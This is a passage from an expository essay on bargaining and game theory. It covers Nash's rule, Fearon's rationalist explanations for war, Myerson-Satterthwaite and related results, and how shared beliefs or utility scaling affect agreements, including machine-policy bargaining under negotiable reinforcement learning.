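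| Equal weights | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | Yes, but the payoffs always sum to 100 |
| Opposed weights, and A objects to B's use of the river | 0, 50 | −20, 80 | No |

Even if A gets all the land, it will let B have at most 46% of the water, and B needs at least 56%. Offering B land in exchange for water does not help, because B would want 4% of the land for each 1% of the water it gave up. A would lose 3.2 points from the land and gain only 1.2 from the water. If A and B understood each other perfectly, they would learn that no division is acceptable to both.

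This conclusion depends on the land and the river being the only things to divide. If A could also pay B in money, and each point's worth of money were the same amount for both, A could keep the land and the river, which together are worth 100 points to it, and pay B 50 points' worth. Each would then have 50 points, which is better than the fallback. But B might also have a protected value and refuse to sell the river at any price.

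### Preferences about other people's lives

A's objection is a preference about what somebody else does. The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that such preferences cause trouble even when an agreement exists. In his example, two men have one copy of the then-notorious *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would most like Prude to have to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each decides for himself what he reads, Lewd reads the book and Prude does not, although both would prefer the reverse. Sen concluded that letting people decide even a very few private matters for themselves can conflict with the principle that a society should never settle for an outcome when everyone prefers another.

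Vanessa Kosoy, who works on AI alignment, has proposed limiting the influence of such preferences by bargaining in two rounds. Her proposal is for a future AI that acts for everyone, and the fallback in the first round is everybody's death. That round calculates each person's utility as if other people's experiences were whatever that person would most like them to be, while keeping the person's own experiences and things that nobody observes as they are. The outcome becomes the fallback for the second round, in which people bargain with their full preferences and can still trade favours. For example, if Alice and Bob each do something that the other finds repulsive but that matters little to the person doing it, both will stop.

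In the first round of the river example, A's objection is ignored, and A gets the land while B gets the water. By A's real values, that outcome is worth −20, compared with 45 if there had been no agreement. Redividing the land and water in the second round cannot help A, because every division that is better for A is worse for B. If A can pay B, it can buy back the river, but if they share the gain from that deal equally, A ends up with 0 and B with 100. If they had bargained over everything at once, with money, they would have ended up with 50 each.

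So when somebody removes A's objection before the bargaining, they are making a moral judgement that A deserves no compensation for how B lives. Kosoy has a good reason for wanting this. Otherwise a person whom millions hate, or a minority whose sex lives disgust the majority, would have to make concessions to everyone else in order to live freely. But the result may still be unacceptable to A, and a party that would do well without a deal can reject the judgement. Few people would reject it in Kosoy's own setting, where the alternative is death. The procedure also needs a rule for what counts as part of each person's own life. If A can see B's dam from the window, the sight is part of A's own experience, so the first round doesn't remove A's objection to it.

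### How known values and power select an agreement

When both parties prefer many possible agreements to their fallbacks, they still have to pick one. In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed that they should choose the agreement that maximizes (*u*_A − *d*_A)(*u*_B − *d*_B), where *u* is each party's utility from the agreement and *d* is its utility from the fallback. He showed that this is the only rule that meets four conditions: the outcome is Pareto-optimal, parties in identical positions get identical payoffs, the scale used to measure each party's utility makes no difference, and removing an option the parties would not have chosen doesn't change the outcome.

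Ruth and Tom's fallback is eating at home, which is worth 30 to each. Multiplying their gains over that fallback gives the café 45 × 40 = 1,800, the trattoria 70 × 15 = 1,050 and the hotel 20 × 10 = 200. No lottery among the restaurants scores higher than the café. If we multiplied all Tom's numbers by ten, every product would grow tenfold and the café would still score highest, so we can apply the rule without comparing his enjoyment with hers. In the land and water example with opposed weights, the trade scores 35 × 35 = 1,225 and the equal split only 25.

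Nash's rule uses each side's fallback, so anyone who can change the fallbacks can change the result. When A and B both value land and water at 50, the rule gives each of them 50. Suppose A can threaten to poison B's wells if the talks fail, which would cut B's fallback to 5 and, because B would retaliate, A's to 40. If B believes the threat, the rule gives A 67.5 and B 32.5, and A never has to poison the wells. This settlement is Pareto-optimal and both sides prefer it to their fallbacks, though few people would call it fair.

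The same threat gains A nothing under Nash's rule when the weights are opposed. A already has all the land, so it could gain more only by taking water, and B would lose four points for each point A gained. The numbers in this example exaggerate the effect, and A would gain a little from the threat under another well-known rule, proposed by Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky. Their rule gives each party the same fraction of the largest gain it could hope for, so A would get 83 and B would get 67. Still, people with different priorities have less to gain by threatening each other than people who want the same thing.

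*Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (van Damme and Lang, 2024) states that under complete information, every major bargaining rule implies that a better fallback never hurts its owner and often helps. The negotiation manual *Getting to Yes* likewise advises readers to improve their best alternative to an agreement.

### Compromise between value systems

The same reasoning applies to people who fight over ideals. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagines deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering of wild animals even if most habitats have to go. They are racing to control the first AI powerful enough to let its owners impose their values on the future. Each side has an even chance of a victory it values at 100, so fighting is worth 50 to each, as it was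 for the Catholics and Protestants in the previous section. But the ecologists may care more about large animals and the variety of species than about the number of insects. The welfarists could then remove 60% of the suffering animals, choosing those the ecologists would miss least and keeping some of every species. Tomasik supposes that each side would value this compromise at 60, compared with 50 for fighting.

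The 60 is an assumption, but half the resources will give each side more than half of what it wants if it can satisfy its most important wishes with part of the resources. With some other values, half the resources give a side less than half of what it wants. Tomasik gives the example of someone who thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. Half the available matter would give this person a quarter of the maximum value, while an even chance at all of it is worth half, so they would rather fight, however well they understood the other side.

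Tomasik accepts that compromises of this kind reward power, because a side that is more likely to win can hold out for more. He also says that a small movement that expects to grow should not settle early for too little, just as the founders of a promising company may refuse to sell. This is sensible advice for one movement, but if each side expects to grow at the other's expense, they may find no terms they both accept.

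Tomasik also wonders why people don't compromise more often. In 2008 the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that charities for and against gun control could each cut some of the spending that offsets the other's and give the money to a cause they both support. Tomasik offers several explanations for why this has not caught on. Each side may think its own dollars do more than the other side's, or be unwilling to admit that they do less. Opposed charities may also do other work that does not cancel out, and donors may give partly to show which side they are on. Better information would help with mistaken beliefs about whose dollars do more, but probably not with donors' desire to show which side they are on.

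### Goods that many people want a little

Preferences about the world beyond one's own life can also create room for agreement. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) defines a moral public good as something many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as an end to poverty in distant countries. In its example, a million people each own a galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of themselves, which nobody else cares about, or with something everyone values, such as flourishing civilisations. Each person values a galaxy of simulations of themselves a thousand times as much as a galaxy of the shared good.

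Suppose a galaxy used for the shared good is worth 1 to each person. A person who acts alone will choose simulations and get 1,000, but if everyone chooses the shared good, each gets 1,000,000. They don't have to care more about each other's values to do this, but each has to learn that the others also value the shared good.

Knowing everyone's values is not enough, however, because someone who keeps their own simulations while everyone else switches gets 999,999 + 1,000 = 1,000,999, more than they would get by joining in. This is the free-rider problem that Alexander raised about political campaigning. Governments usually solve it by taxing people. Forethought had hoped that future technology would make voluntary contracts work instead, but found the problem surprisingly hard to avoid.

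The number of people also matters. In a more detailed model, there are ten billion people and $100 trillion, and each person values their own projects five billion times as much as the shared good. Neither a dictator who owned everything nor ten billion equal owners acting separately would spend anything on the shared good, but equal owners who coordinated would spend $99 trillion on it. These figures depend heavily on assuming that the value of both goods grows in proportion to spending. People who always give a fixed share of their income to moral causes, as many seem to do now, would not give more if others matched them. People might also coordinate to fund something bad that they all want.

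### When one side does not know what the other would give up

So far, everyone has known everyone's payoffs. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asks what happens when they don't. Fearon argues that because war is destructive, two governments that could foresee its result would both do better to agree on that result without fighting. To explain a war between rational governments, one therefore has to identify what prevented such an agreement.

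Suppose A and B dispute a territory. If they divide it peacefully, A gets a share *x*, B gets the rest, and each side's payoff is its share. If they fight, A wins everything with probability *p*. War costs A *c*_A and B *c*_B, measured against how much each cares about the territory, so a government that cares little has a high cost even if it expects few casualties. A's expected payoff from war is *p* − *c*_A, and B's is 1 − *p* − *c*_B. Both sides therefore prefer peace when *x* is between *p* − *c*_A and *p* + *c*_B, which is called the bargaining range. Its width is the sum of the two costs, so some peaceful division is always better for both sides than war.

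The result holds only if the prize is divisible, neither side enjoys gambling over it, and *p* has one true value. Governments can disagree about who would win, but that dispute is about facts, and the next section covers it. Here both sides know *p*, but A does not know how much B is willing to suffer.

If *p* = 0.6 and *c*_A = 0.1, war is worth 0.5 to A. B's cost of war is equally likely to be 0.1 (a tough B) or 0.4 (a soft B), and only B knows which. A makes one demand, and B either accepts it or goes to war. A tough B will accept any demand up to 0.7, while a soft B will accept any demand, including one for everything. If A demands 0.7, it gets 0.7 for certain. If A demands everything, it is equally likely to get 1 or a war worth 0.5, for an average of 0.75. A therefore demands everything, which leads to war half the time.

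| | B is tough | B is soft |
|---|---|---|
| A does not know which and demands everything | War: A 0.5, B 0.3 | Peace: A 1, B 0 |
| A knows which | Peace: A 0.7, B 0.3 | Peace: A 1, B 0 |

If A knew B's cost of fighting, there would never be a war. But B would gain nothing from being understood, because A would take the whole benefit of peace and leave B only as well off as if it had fought.

A soft B might even do better if A didn't know it was soft. If A thought that B was more than 60% likely to be tough, demanding everything would get A less than 0.7 on average, so A would settle for 0.7. A soft B would then keep 0.3 of the territory instead of nothing. There would be no war in either case, and if A learned that B was soft, B would only lose territory. A soft B therefore has good reason to conceal its cost of fighting, or to bluff.

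Asking B how tough it is doesn't help. If A made a smaller demand whenever B claimed to be tough, a soft B would make the claim too, and A would learn nothing. Fearon proves that if B can say anything without penalty, A makes the same demand whatever B says and the risk of war stays the same, at least when A does not choose its demands at random.

A's promise to be fair does not remove B's incentive to lie. Suppose A agrees to stop at the middle of the bargaining range once B reveals how much it would lose by fighting. A tough B would get 0.4 and a soft B 0.25, so a soft B would still claim to be tough. To be believed, a tough B has to run a serious risk of the war that both sides want to avoid, for example through a mobilisation that might get out of hand, because a soft B would copy a safer signal. If the mobilisation has a 37.5% chance of causing a war, a soft B that copied it would expect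 0.625 × 0.4 = 0.25, no more than it gets by being honest. A tough B would expect about 0.36, which is more than the 0.3 it would get from war.

Fearon sees this problem in July 1914. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the secretary of state had written three days earlier that there was sure to be "some blustering in St. Petersburg". The German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, concealed how strongly Germany supported Austria's plans because he did not want Germany to look like the aggressor. For the same reason, he avoided asking Britain directly what it would do. Britain gave a stronger warning only on 29 July, when it had become harder for anyone to back down. The case fits the theory well, but historians still argue over how much some of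 the leaders wanted war.

In the numerical example, A could have avoided war without any information about B by demanding 0.6, which even a tough B would accept. A prefers that to fighting, but would rather gamble on getting everything. Van Damme and Lang study disputes like this, in which everyone knows that some agreement beats disagreement but not how much the other side would suffer without one. They prove that if the parties are dividing a fixed total, and every combination of fallbacks is possible, an arrangement that always produces an efficient agreement cannot give a party better expected terms for having a better fallback, because everyone would then claim to have one.

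A mediator who could impose a division of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B would therefore prevent war. The mediator would have to give a soft B as much as a tough one, so a soft B would benefit from others not knowing that it is soft. A would object to this division, because it expects 0.75 from making its own demand.

### Promises that nobody can enforce, and things that cannot be divided

Fearon's second explanation for war applies even when neither side has secrets. Suppose the territory yields 1 a year forever, and both sides value next year's yield at 90% of this year's, so having all of it forever is worth 10. A has a 30% chance of winning a war now, but will have a 70% chance from next year. Fighting reduces each side's payoff by 1, so if B attacks now, it can expect 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6.

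If A took 30% of the yield every year, B would get 7 and A would get 3. Both prefer that to a war now, which is worth only 2 to A. But next year A will be strong enough to demand 80%, because B's best alternative will then be a war worth 2. Even if A gives B all of this year's yield, B can expect only 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 from peace. B therefore attacks now to avoid the peace it would have to accept later, although it knows exactly what A wants and believes that A would rather avoid the war.

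Fearon thinks this problem contributed to the Winter War of 1939. Stalin wanted some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused partly because they feared he would use the islands to press them for more. The same problem arises if attacking first brings a large advantage. In the earlier example with a tough B, no peaceful division is stable if striking first instead of second raises A's chance of winning by more than 0.2, the sum of the two costs. Fearon doubts many wars start for this reason alone, but a smaller advantage still narrows the range of divisions that both sides will respect.

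Better understanding doesn't solve these problems, and may make B more certain that it should attack. B needs someone who can enforce A's promise, or A has to give up some of its future strength. Fearon suggests that European powers that had gained territory sometimes gave up strength in this way by letting their rivals gain some too.

Fearon's third explanation for war is indivisible goods. If only one prince can sit on a throne, A's share must be 0 or 1, and both may fall outside the bargaining range. Fearon finds this explanation less convincing because governments can usually add money or other issues to the deal, or take turns. The United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and Mafia bosses have reportedly used lotteries to share out building contracts. When a bargain over the Spanish throne failed before the Franco-Prussian war of 1870, nobody suggested that the candidates alternate,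 but Fearon attributes this to custom and domestic politics rather than to the nature of thrones.

A lottery also needs enforcing. With *p* = 0.6, both sides would accept a draw that gave A a 60% chance of the throne. But if A lost, it would have nothing, while a war would still be worth 0.5 to it, so A would prefer to fight. For someone with a protected value, custom and politics may not be the real obstacle to a settlement. A person who thinks that abortion is killing will not regard a payment, or a rule that alternates each year, as half a solution. Fearon's model can represent such a person only by excluding those settlements from the available options.

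### When both sides have something to hide

In Fearon's example, only B had a secret. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite studied the simplest case in which both sides have one. A seller owns an object that a buyer may want. Each knows only what the object is worth to themselves, and it is uncertain who values it more. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa and Skreta, 2026) states their theorem that no procedure can guarantee a trade whenever the buyer values the object more, if taking part is voluntary and no outsider puts in money. The theorem covers every way of bargaining, including long negotiations and the use of skilled mediators.

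One rule does make people honest, but it needs money from outside the trade. The buyer and seller each state their value for the object. If the buyer's is higher, they trade, with the buyer paying the seller's stated value and the seller receiving the buyer's. Neither can gain by lying, because their own statement affects whether they trade but not the price they face. If the object is worth 4 to the seller and 9 to the buyer, the buyer pays 4 and the seller receives 9. Each gains 5, but the trade created only 5, so somebody else has to supply the other 5. The theorem shows that no better-designed rule can avoid a shortfall altogether.

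The loss need not be large. Suppose the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If both were honest, trade would produce an average gain of 1/6. The best available procedure produces 9/64, or about 84% of that. The two can achieve this by each naming a price in secret and trading halfway between the prices if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's. In the equilibrium that achieves it, a buyer with value *b* offers ⅔*b* + 1/12 and a seller with value *s* asks for ⅔*s* + ¼, so they trade only if *b* exceeds *s* by at least ¼. For example, a buyer with value 0.6 offers about 0.48 and a seller with value 0.4 asks for about 0.52, so they miss a deal worth 0.2 to them jointly.

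The procedure misses 44% of the worthwhile trades but loses only 16% of the gain, because the trades it misses are those with small gains. This is tolerable if a missed trade just means that the owner keeps an object, but the number of failures matters more if each one means a strike or a war. The value of the fallback would then have to include the harm done by the strike or war.

The theorem concerns a single object that one party owns. Figueroa and Skreta show that with two different assets, whether a fully efficient procedure can exist depends on who owns what. It can exist if each party owns one of two things that are worth more together, such as two patents needed for the same product, because whoever wants to complete the pair will pay more than the other needs to give up their half. If one party owns both, no such procedure can exist. So who owns the assets can make a dispute easier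 or harder to settle, even when values are equally well hidden.

### Knowing only the total

Most real negotiations involve many issues, and the parties may know roughly how much they could gain in total without knowing which issues the gain would come from. *A Theory of Efficient Negotiations* (Jackson, Sonnenschein and Xing, 2016) shows that knowing the rough total can be enough to reach an efficient agreement.

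In their example, Alice has four rugs that Bob might buy. She values two at 0 and two at 8, and he values two at 2 and two at 10. Each of the four possible pairs of values occurs once, but nobody knows which rug has which pair. Bob should buy the three rugs other than the one that Alice values at 8 and he values at 2. Those three are worth 8 in total to Alice and 22 to Bob, so both know that they can gain 14 between them. But Alice does not know which of the two rugs she values at 8 is worth 10 to Bob.

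If Alice and Bob haggle over each rug separately, they will not reach an efficient result. Two of the rugs are worthless to Alice, but to sell both immediately she would have to ask no more than 2 for each. She is tempted to ask for more because Bob may value one of them at 10, so they take longer to agree.

If they can bargain over bundles, Alice can offer Bob the two rugs she doesn't want plus whichever of the others he prefers, for 15 in total. Bob picks the one he values at 10, and each of them gains 7. Neither has to find out the other's value for every rug, because Bob uses his own values when he chooses.

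Jackson and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose the two parties know the largest total gain, can make payments, and can take turns making offers that cover all the issues and demand a share of the total. In every equilibrium, they agree immediately and get the whole gain. If they expected to waste some of it, either could propose a deal that both knew was better. They also have little reason to lie about their values, because lying can only reduce the total they have to share. Patience determines how they share the gain. If each values a gain in the next round at 95% of the same gain now, whoever makes the first offer gets about 51%.

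*Negotiations with Multidimensional Uncertainty and the Efficiency of Integrated Deals* (Jackson, Sonnenschein and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to cases where the parties know the total only approximately or not at all, and tests it in the laboratory. *Beyond Dividing the Pie* (Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler, 2023) also finds in experiments that bundling matters, though extra information sometimes backfires.

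The theorem may help explain why strikes are rare even though unions and employers know little about each other's priorities. Jackson and colleagues cite figures showing that the United States never lost more than half of one per cent of working days to strikes in any year between 1948 and 2005. Pay, pensions, hours and sick leave can all go into one contract, and both sides may have a fair idea of what a contract is worth. However, strikes could be rare for other reasons, such as the weakness of many unions.

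A and B can leave the details of each other's values to the bargaining, but the theorem applies only if they already know how much they can gain in total by agreeing. Knowing this sometimes takes a lot of understanding. In Fearon's example, the total gain from peace is the sum of the two sides' costs of war, which is 0.2 if B is tough and 0.5 if B is soft. A does not know which type B is, so the theorem does not apply. It also does not apply to the land and water example if A is unsure whether B's priorities are the opposite of A's or the same, because they can gain 70 points over their fallbacks in the first case and only 10 in the second.

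## What theory says about sharing a model of the world

Fearon's two governments agreed about who would probably win a war, but most real opponents also disagree about facts. Suppose two parties settled all their factual disagreements, and so had a shared world model, but each still wanted what it had wanted before. A theorem published by the economist John Harsanyi in 1955 shows that they would have surprisingly little left to argue about. Later results show that settling the facts might also cause the parties to lose some agreements, because some are possible only while people expect different things or while nobody knows what will happen.

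### What remains to settle

A policy, in this literature, is a plan for what to do in every situation that might come up. Desai, Critch and Russell, in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, apply Harsanyi's theorem to two parties who jointly own a machine and have to choose its policy, π. If they hold the same beliefs, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises

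*w*_A E[*U*_A; π] + *w*_B E[*U*_B; π]

where E[*U*_A; π] is the utility A expects from the policy. The weights *w*_A and *w*_B are at least zero and add up to 1, and they stay the same whatever happens after the policy starts.

The proof is geometric. We can plot each policy as a point, with A's expected utility on one axis and B's on the other. The parties can choose between two policies at random, with any odds, so every point on the line between two available points is also available. The available points therefore form a convex shape, meaning one with no dents. We can draw a straight line through any point on the shape's outer edge without cutting into the shape, and the slope of that line gives the weights.

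For Ruth and Tom, the trattoria has the highest sum if Ruth's weight is above 0.5, the café if it is between about 0.32 and 0.5, and the jazz club if it is lower. The hotel never has the highest sum, because both of them like it less than the café. Nash's rule from the previous section picks the café, which amounts to giving Ruth a weight of about 0.47.

This suggests that a shared world model can help Ruth and Tom even if they want different evenings. Once they agree on the facts and on each other's utility functions, they only have to negotiate one number.

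However, the theorem does not specify which number they should choose. A policy that serves A alone, with *w*_A = 1, can be Pareto-optimal, but *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* acknowledges that no one would expect two nations to agree to it. The theorem also does not account for fallbacks, so it allows the jazz club, which Ruth would refuse.

The parties also have to use the same weights when they add up their utilities. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, proves this for distant agents who cannot communicate but might still take each other's values into account. Suppose A and B agree on all the facts and care about each other, and each can do a favour that lowers its own utility by 1 and raises the other's by 3. If each gives its own utility a weight of 0.8 and the other's 0.2, a favour scores −0.8 + 0.6 = −0.2, so neither does one. If both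 used equal weights, both would do the favour and each would gain 2.

### Comparing one person's utility with another's

Equal weights mean nothing until someone has fixed the scale of each person's utilities. If Ruth multiplies all her numbers by ten, Nash's rule gives the same answer, but an equally weighted sum would then favor the trattoria by a wide margin. *Fair Utilitarianism* reports an older objection from Amartya Sen and John Weymark that these utilities record how people choose between gambles, and that it takes a separate argument to show they also measure how well off people are. Several recent authors have defended the connection between these utilities and well-being.

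A common remedy is to score each person's worst outcome 0 and their best 1 before adding. *Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) shows that this is the only rule that satisfies a weakened version of the conditions that Kenneth Arrow had proved no voting rule could meet together. For Ruth and Tom, the trattoria and the café tie at 1.45.

But the result depends on which outcomes are on the list. Suppose somebody mentions a karaoke bar that Ruth rates at 50 and Tom at −100. Tom's scale now has to extend down to −100, so the difference between his other options shrinks. The trattoria now scores 1.73 and the café 1.60, so Ruth gets her favourite because of a place that neither of them would choose.

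Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, argue that some dependence of this kind is right. In their example, four of five children would get 1,001 toys under one plan and 1,000 under another. The fifth would die under the first plan and be cured under the second. If we only count who prefers which plan, the first wins four to one. If we also consider that each of the other four could have been the one to die, an extra toy looks trivial on their preference scales, and the second plan wins easily.

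Peitler and Schlag derive two rules from two sets of conditions. The first scales each person's utility over the available options, and the second scales it over everything possible in that setting. If the two plans are the only available options, the first rule sets each child's utility to 0 for one plan and 1 for the other, so the result is again a four-to-one vote for letting a child die. The second rule avoids this, but somebody has to decide what counts as possible.

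The choice of scale can matter in ordinary policy. In another of Peitler and Schlag's examples, a firm with no production costs charges students $20 and adults $35, and a law could make it charge everyone $30. Consumer surplus is the difference between what buyers are willing to pay and what they actually pay.

| | Separate prices | One price |
|---|---|---|
| Students' surplus | $10,000 | $2,500 |
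| Adults' surplus | $61,250 | $80,000 |
| Total | $71,250 | $82,500 |
| Students' surplus as a share of its maximum | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Adults' surplus as a share of its maximum | 0.25 | 0.33 |

The single price is better if we add up dollars, but separate prices are better, by 0.50 to 0.39, if we add up the shares and there are as many students as adults. Two legislators could accept every figure in this table and still vote differently, because they disagree about how much a student's dollar should count.

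Rescaling also doesn't protect a party's fallback, and Treutlein objects to it for this reason. If an evening at home were worth 60 to Tom, the rule with the karaoke bar on the list would still send him to the trattoria, which is worth 45 to him, so he would do better to stay home. Rescaling also rewards exaggeration. Ruth could break the original tie by claiming that she would hate the café as much as a quarrel. People have reasons to misreport what they want whenever a formula depends on it.

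### When the parties expect different things

Harsanyi's theorem requires shared beliefs, and *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* derives a replacement for when beliefs differ. Desai and colleagues illustrate the result with a cake that a robot will divide between Alice and Bob. A whole cake is worth 30 to either of them, half a cake 20 and no cake 0. In their example, the two disagree about whether the robot's camera will show the cake with a red or a green tint, but a disagreement about the weather would give the same result. Suppose Alice thinks rain is 90% likely and Bob thinks it is 10% likely.

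| Policy | Alice expects | Bob expects | Each would expect if both thought rain 50% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the cake | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Alice gets it all if it rains, otherwise Bob does | 27 | 27 | 15 |

Both prefer the second policy, which is in effect a bet. Each expects 0.9 of the cake on average, which adds up to 1.8 cakes. If they had the same beliefs, their expected shares would add up to 1, so they could not both expect more than half. Sharing a model of the world would therefore remove a deal they both like.

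No fixed weights would lead the robot to carry out this bet. With roughly equal weights it would always split the cake, and with very unequal ones it would always favour the same person. To find the right rule, we can start from what the parties want before anything happens, which is a policy that maximises *w*_A E_A[*U*_A] + *w*_B E_B[*U*_B], where each expectation uses that party's own beliefs. Each expectation is a sum over everything the robot might observe. So when the robot observes some event *o*, it should choose the action that maximises

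*w*_A P_A(*o*) E_A[*U*_A | *o*] + *w*_B P_B(*o*) E_B[*U*_B | *o*]

where P_A(*o*) is the probability that A had given to the event. The robot multiplies each party's weight by how well that party predicted what happened. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and it rains, Alice's becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 13.5, splitting it scores 10 and giving it to Bob scores 1.5. If their beliefs had been the same, both weights would have changed by the same factor, and we would be back at Harsanyi's theorem.

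If Alice and Bob each repeated their predictions every day, three rainy days in a row would leave Alice with 729 times Bob's weight. Because she was right about the weather, she would then decide almost everything, including matters unrelated to it.

Desai and colleagues tried the rule in a small simulation. A machine moves across a grid that contains two goals, one for each owner. The first owner believes every move works, and the second believes the ground is icy and one move in five goes wrong. The machine first headed for the second owner's goal, but after eight moves without a slip it turned towards the first owner's. If the second owner was right about the ice, the chance of eight moves without a slip was only about 17%. That owner would have expected to do well until the machine turned, and much worse afterwards. The researchers acknowledge that an owner in this position may want to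 end the cooperation. A policy that was best for both owners when they signed is not necessarily stable, so someone may have to enforce it.

The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and that neither wants to revise their own after learning the other's. The second assumption is odd if Bob has seen a weather report that Alice has not, because she should want to read it and might give up some of her weight in exchange. The paper leaves that trade, and the problem of getting people to report their beliefs honestly, to later work.

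Bets like this can still help settle a larger dispute. Suppose the owner of a company thinks its profits will double, and a buyer thinks they won't. They may never agree on a price, but they can agree that the buyer will pay more if profits double.

Different beliefs can also get in the way of trade. In Treutlein's model, each agent helps agents with different values in proportion to how likely it thinks it is that such agents exist and will help in return. As agents become more confident that others mostly share their values, they offer less help to those who don't and expect to benefit less from the help they get back. An agent that is sure everyone shares its values expects no gains from trade. In one version of the model, the gains from cooperation fall roughly with the square of the probability that agents assign to others having different values, so halving that probability leaves about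 a quarter of the gains.

### Agreements that rest on somebody's error

The economists Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler (2004) used a less appealing example of a deal that depends on different beliefs. Two men want to fight a duel because each is confident that he will win. If victory is worth 100 to each man, staying at home 60 and defeat 0, and each thinks he has a 90% chance of winning, then each values the duel at 90 and prefers it to staying at home. If they agreed on each man's chance of winning, their two values for the duel would add up to 100, so at least one man would value it at less than 60 and stay at home.

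The French philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. People agree on an option only because differences in their beliefs happen to offset differences in what they want. Both men want a duel, but they want opposite results, and at least one is badly wrong about the odds. Mongin thought such agreement gave an outsider little reason to approve of the option.

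The legislators who backed the endangered species law for different reasons are in a better position than the duellists, because the legislators' reasons could all be right. The duellists' reasons contradict each other, so their agreement would collapse if they compared those reasons honestly. A rough test of whether an agreement deserves to survive greater understanding is whether the parties' reasons for it could all be right.

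Mongin also proved that the problem is general. In Peitler and Schlag's summary, a society whose members hold different beliefs cannot both respect every unanimous preference and choose rationally from a single set of beliefs and values. A magistrate who weighted both men equally, and held any single view of the odds, would value the duel at 100 in total and a quiet morning at 120, and so would have to overrule the men or give up having a consistent view. Gilboa and his co-authors would let the magistrate ignore unanimity when it depends on disputed probabilities. By contrast, the machine in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* evaluates each man's prospects using his own beliefs, so it would let them fight.

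I would treat the cake bet differently from the duel, although the mathematics is similar. Nobody gets hurt over the cake, and adults may bet with their own property. But if we compare their utilities on the scales given, the bet lowers the total from 40 to 30 whatever the weather, so it benefits both of them only in their expectations.

### Knowledge that arrives too early

The duel goes ahead because at least one man is wrong. Other agreements don't require anyone to be wrong, but they depend on nobody knowing yet how things will turn out, so learning the outcome early can prevent them. The economist Jack Hirshleifer described this problem, now known as the Hirshleifer effect, in 1971.

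Suppose two farmers in neighbouring valleys both know that frost will destroy exactly one of their crops, and that each crop is equally likely to be hit. The surviving crop will yield 100 sacks. The farmers can agree to split it equally, so that each is certain to get 50. If each farmer's utility is the square root of the number of sacks received, the agreement gives each a utility of about 7.1. Without it, each has an even chance of a utility of 10 or 0, for an expected utility of 5.

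Now suppose a reliable forecast shows which valley it will be before the farmers have signed. The lucky farmer no longer has any reason to share, so there is no deal, even though the forecast is true, both farmers believe it, and they understand each other perfectly. Before the forecast, each farmer could expect only 5 if it was going to be published, so both would have voted against publishing it.

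But information often has other uses. If the forecast let the unlucky farmer plant a hardier crop and save 60 sacks, each could expect about 8.87 without any insurance, compared with 7.1 before. They would do slightly better still, at about 8.94, if they signed the agreement first and read the forecast afterwards. The order matters because the agreement has to bind the farmer who turns out to be lucky, so they must make it before either knows who that will be. Similarly, two political parties may find it easier to agree on a fair electoral law while neither knows which will be ahead at the next election.

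### Hidden costs and hidden strength

In the farmers' case, neither side knows the important fact, but in a crisis between governments, each side usually knows something about itself that the other does not. In *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (2011), Fey and Ramsay compare secrets about how much a war would cost a government with secrets about how strong its army is. The army's strength is a matter of fact, but the cost, as before, is relative to how much the government cares about the prize, so it depends partly on the government's values.

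Fey and Ramsay assume that the prize is divisible, that war is costly and that a peaceful settlement wastes nothing. Both sides start with the same beliefs about how likely each secret is, and one side's secret carries no information about the other's. Either side can reject a settlement after seeing its terms and fight instead.

To get results that hold for every possible way of negotiating, with or without mediators, they used a standard tool called the revelation principle. Imagine that each government, instead of negotiating, tells a clerk its secret, and the clerk then negotiates as a government with that secret would have. No government gains by lying to the clerk, because it could already have copied the tactics of a government with a different secret. So if no arrangement with honest reports can guarantee peace, no other procedure can either.

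When only the costs of war are secret, some procedure can guarantee peace. Giving each side a share equal to its known chance of winning, like the mediator's 0.6 and 0.4 in the previous section, is better than war for both, however small their costs. Fey and Ramsay also show that if costs can be as low as zero, every procedure that always keeps the peace must give each side that same share on average, whatever its costs. Otherwise, a government with high costs would pretend to have low ones, as in Fearon's model. A government can therefore gain from being more willing to fight only under procedures that sometimes end in war.

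Secret strength is harder to deal with. Suppose each army is equally likely to be strong or weak, and A's chance of winning is as follows.

| | B is strong | B is weak |
|---|---|---|
| A is strong | 50% | 80% |
| A is weak | 20% | 50% |

If A is strong and knows nothing about B, it expects to win a war 65% of the time. If each side loses 0.1 by fighting, war is worth 0.55 to a strong A and, by the same reasoning, 0.55 to a strong B. A procedure that always keeps the peace has to offer a strong side at least that much on average. It has to offer a weak side the same, because a weak side would otherwise pretend to be strong. The two sides together therefore need at least 1.10, but there is only 1 to divide, so no procedure can always prevent war.

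If war cost each side 0.2, a strong side would need only 0.45, so an even split would keep the peace. In this example, the two sides' costs must total at least 0.3. If they total less, a rich third party could make up the difference, here by adding 0.1 to the prize. Above the threshold, the result guarantees only that there is some procedure that keeps the peace. In a simpler model where one government makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, that procedure keeps the peace only if the costs are at least twice the threshold.

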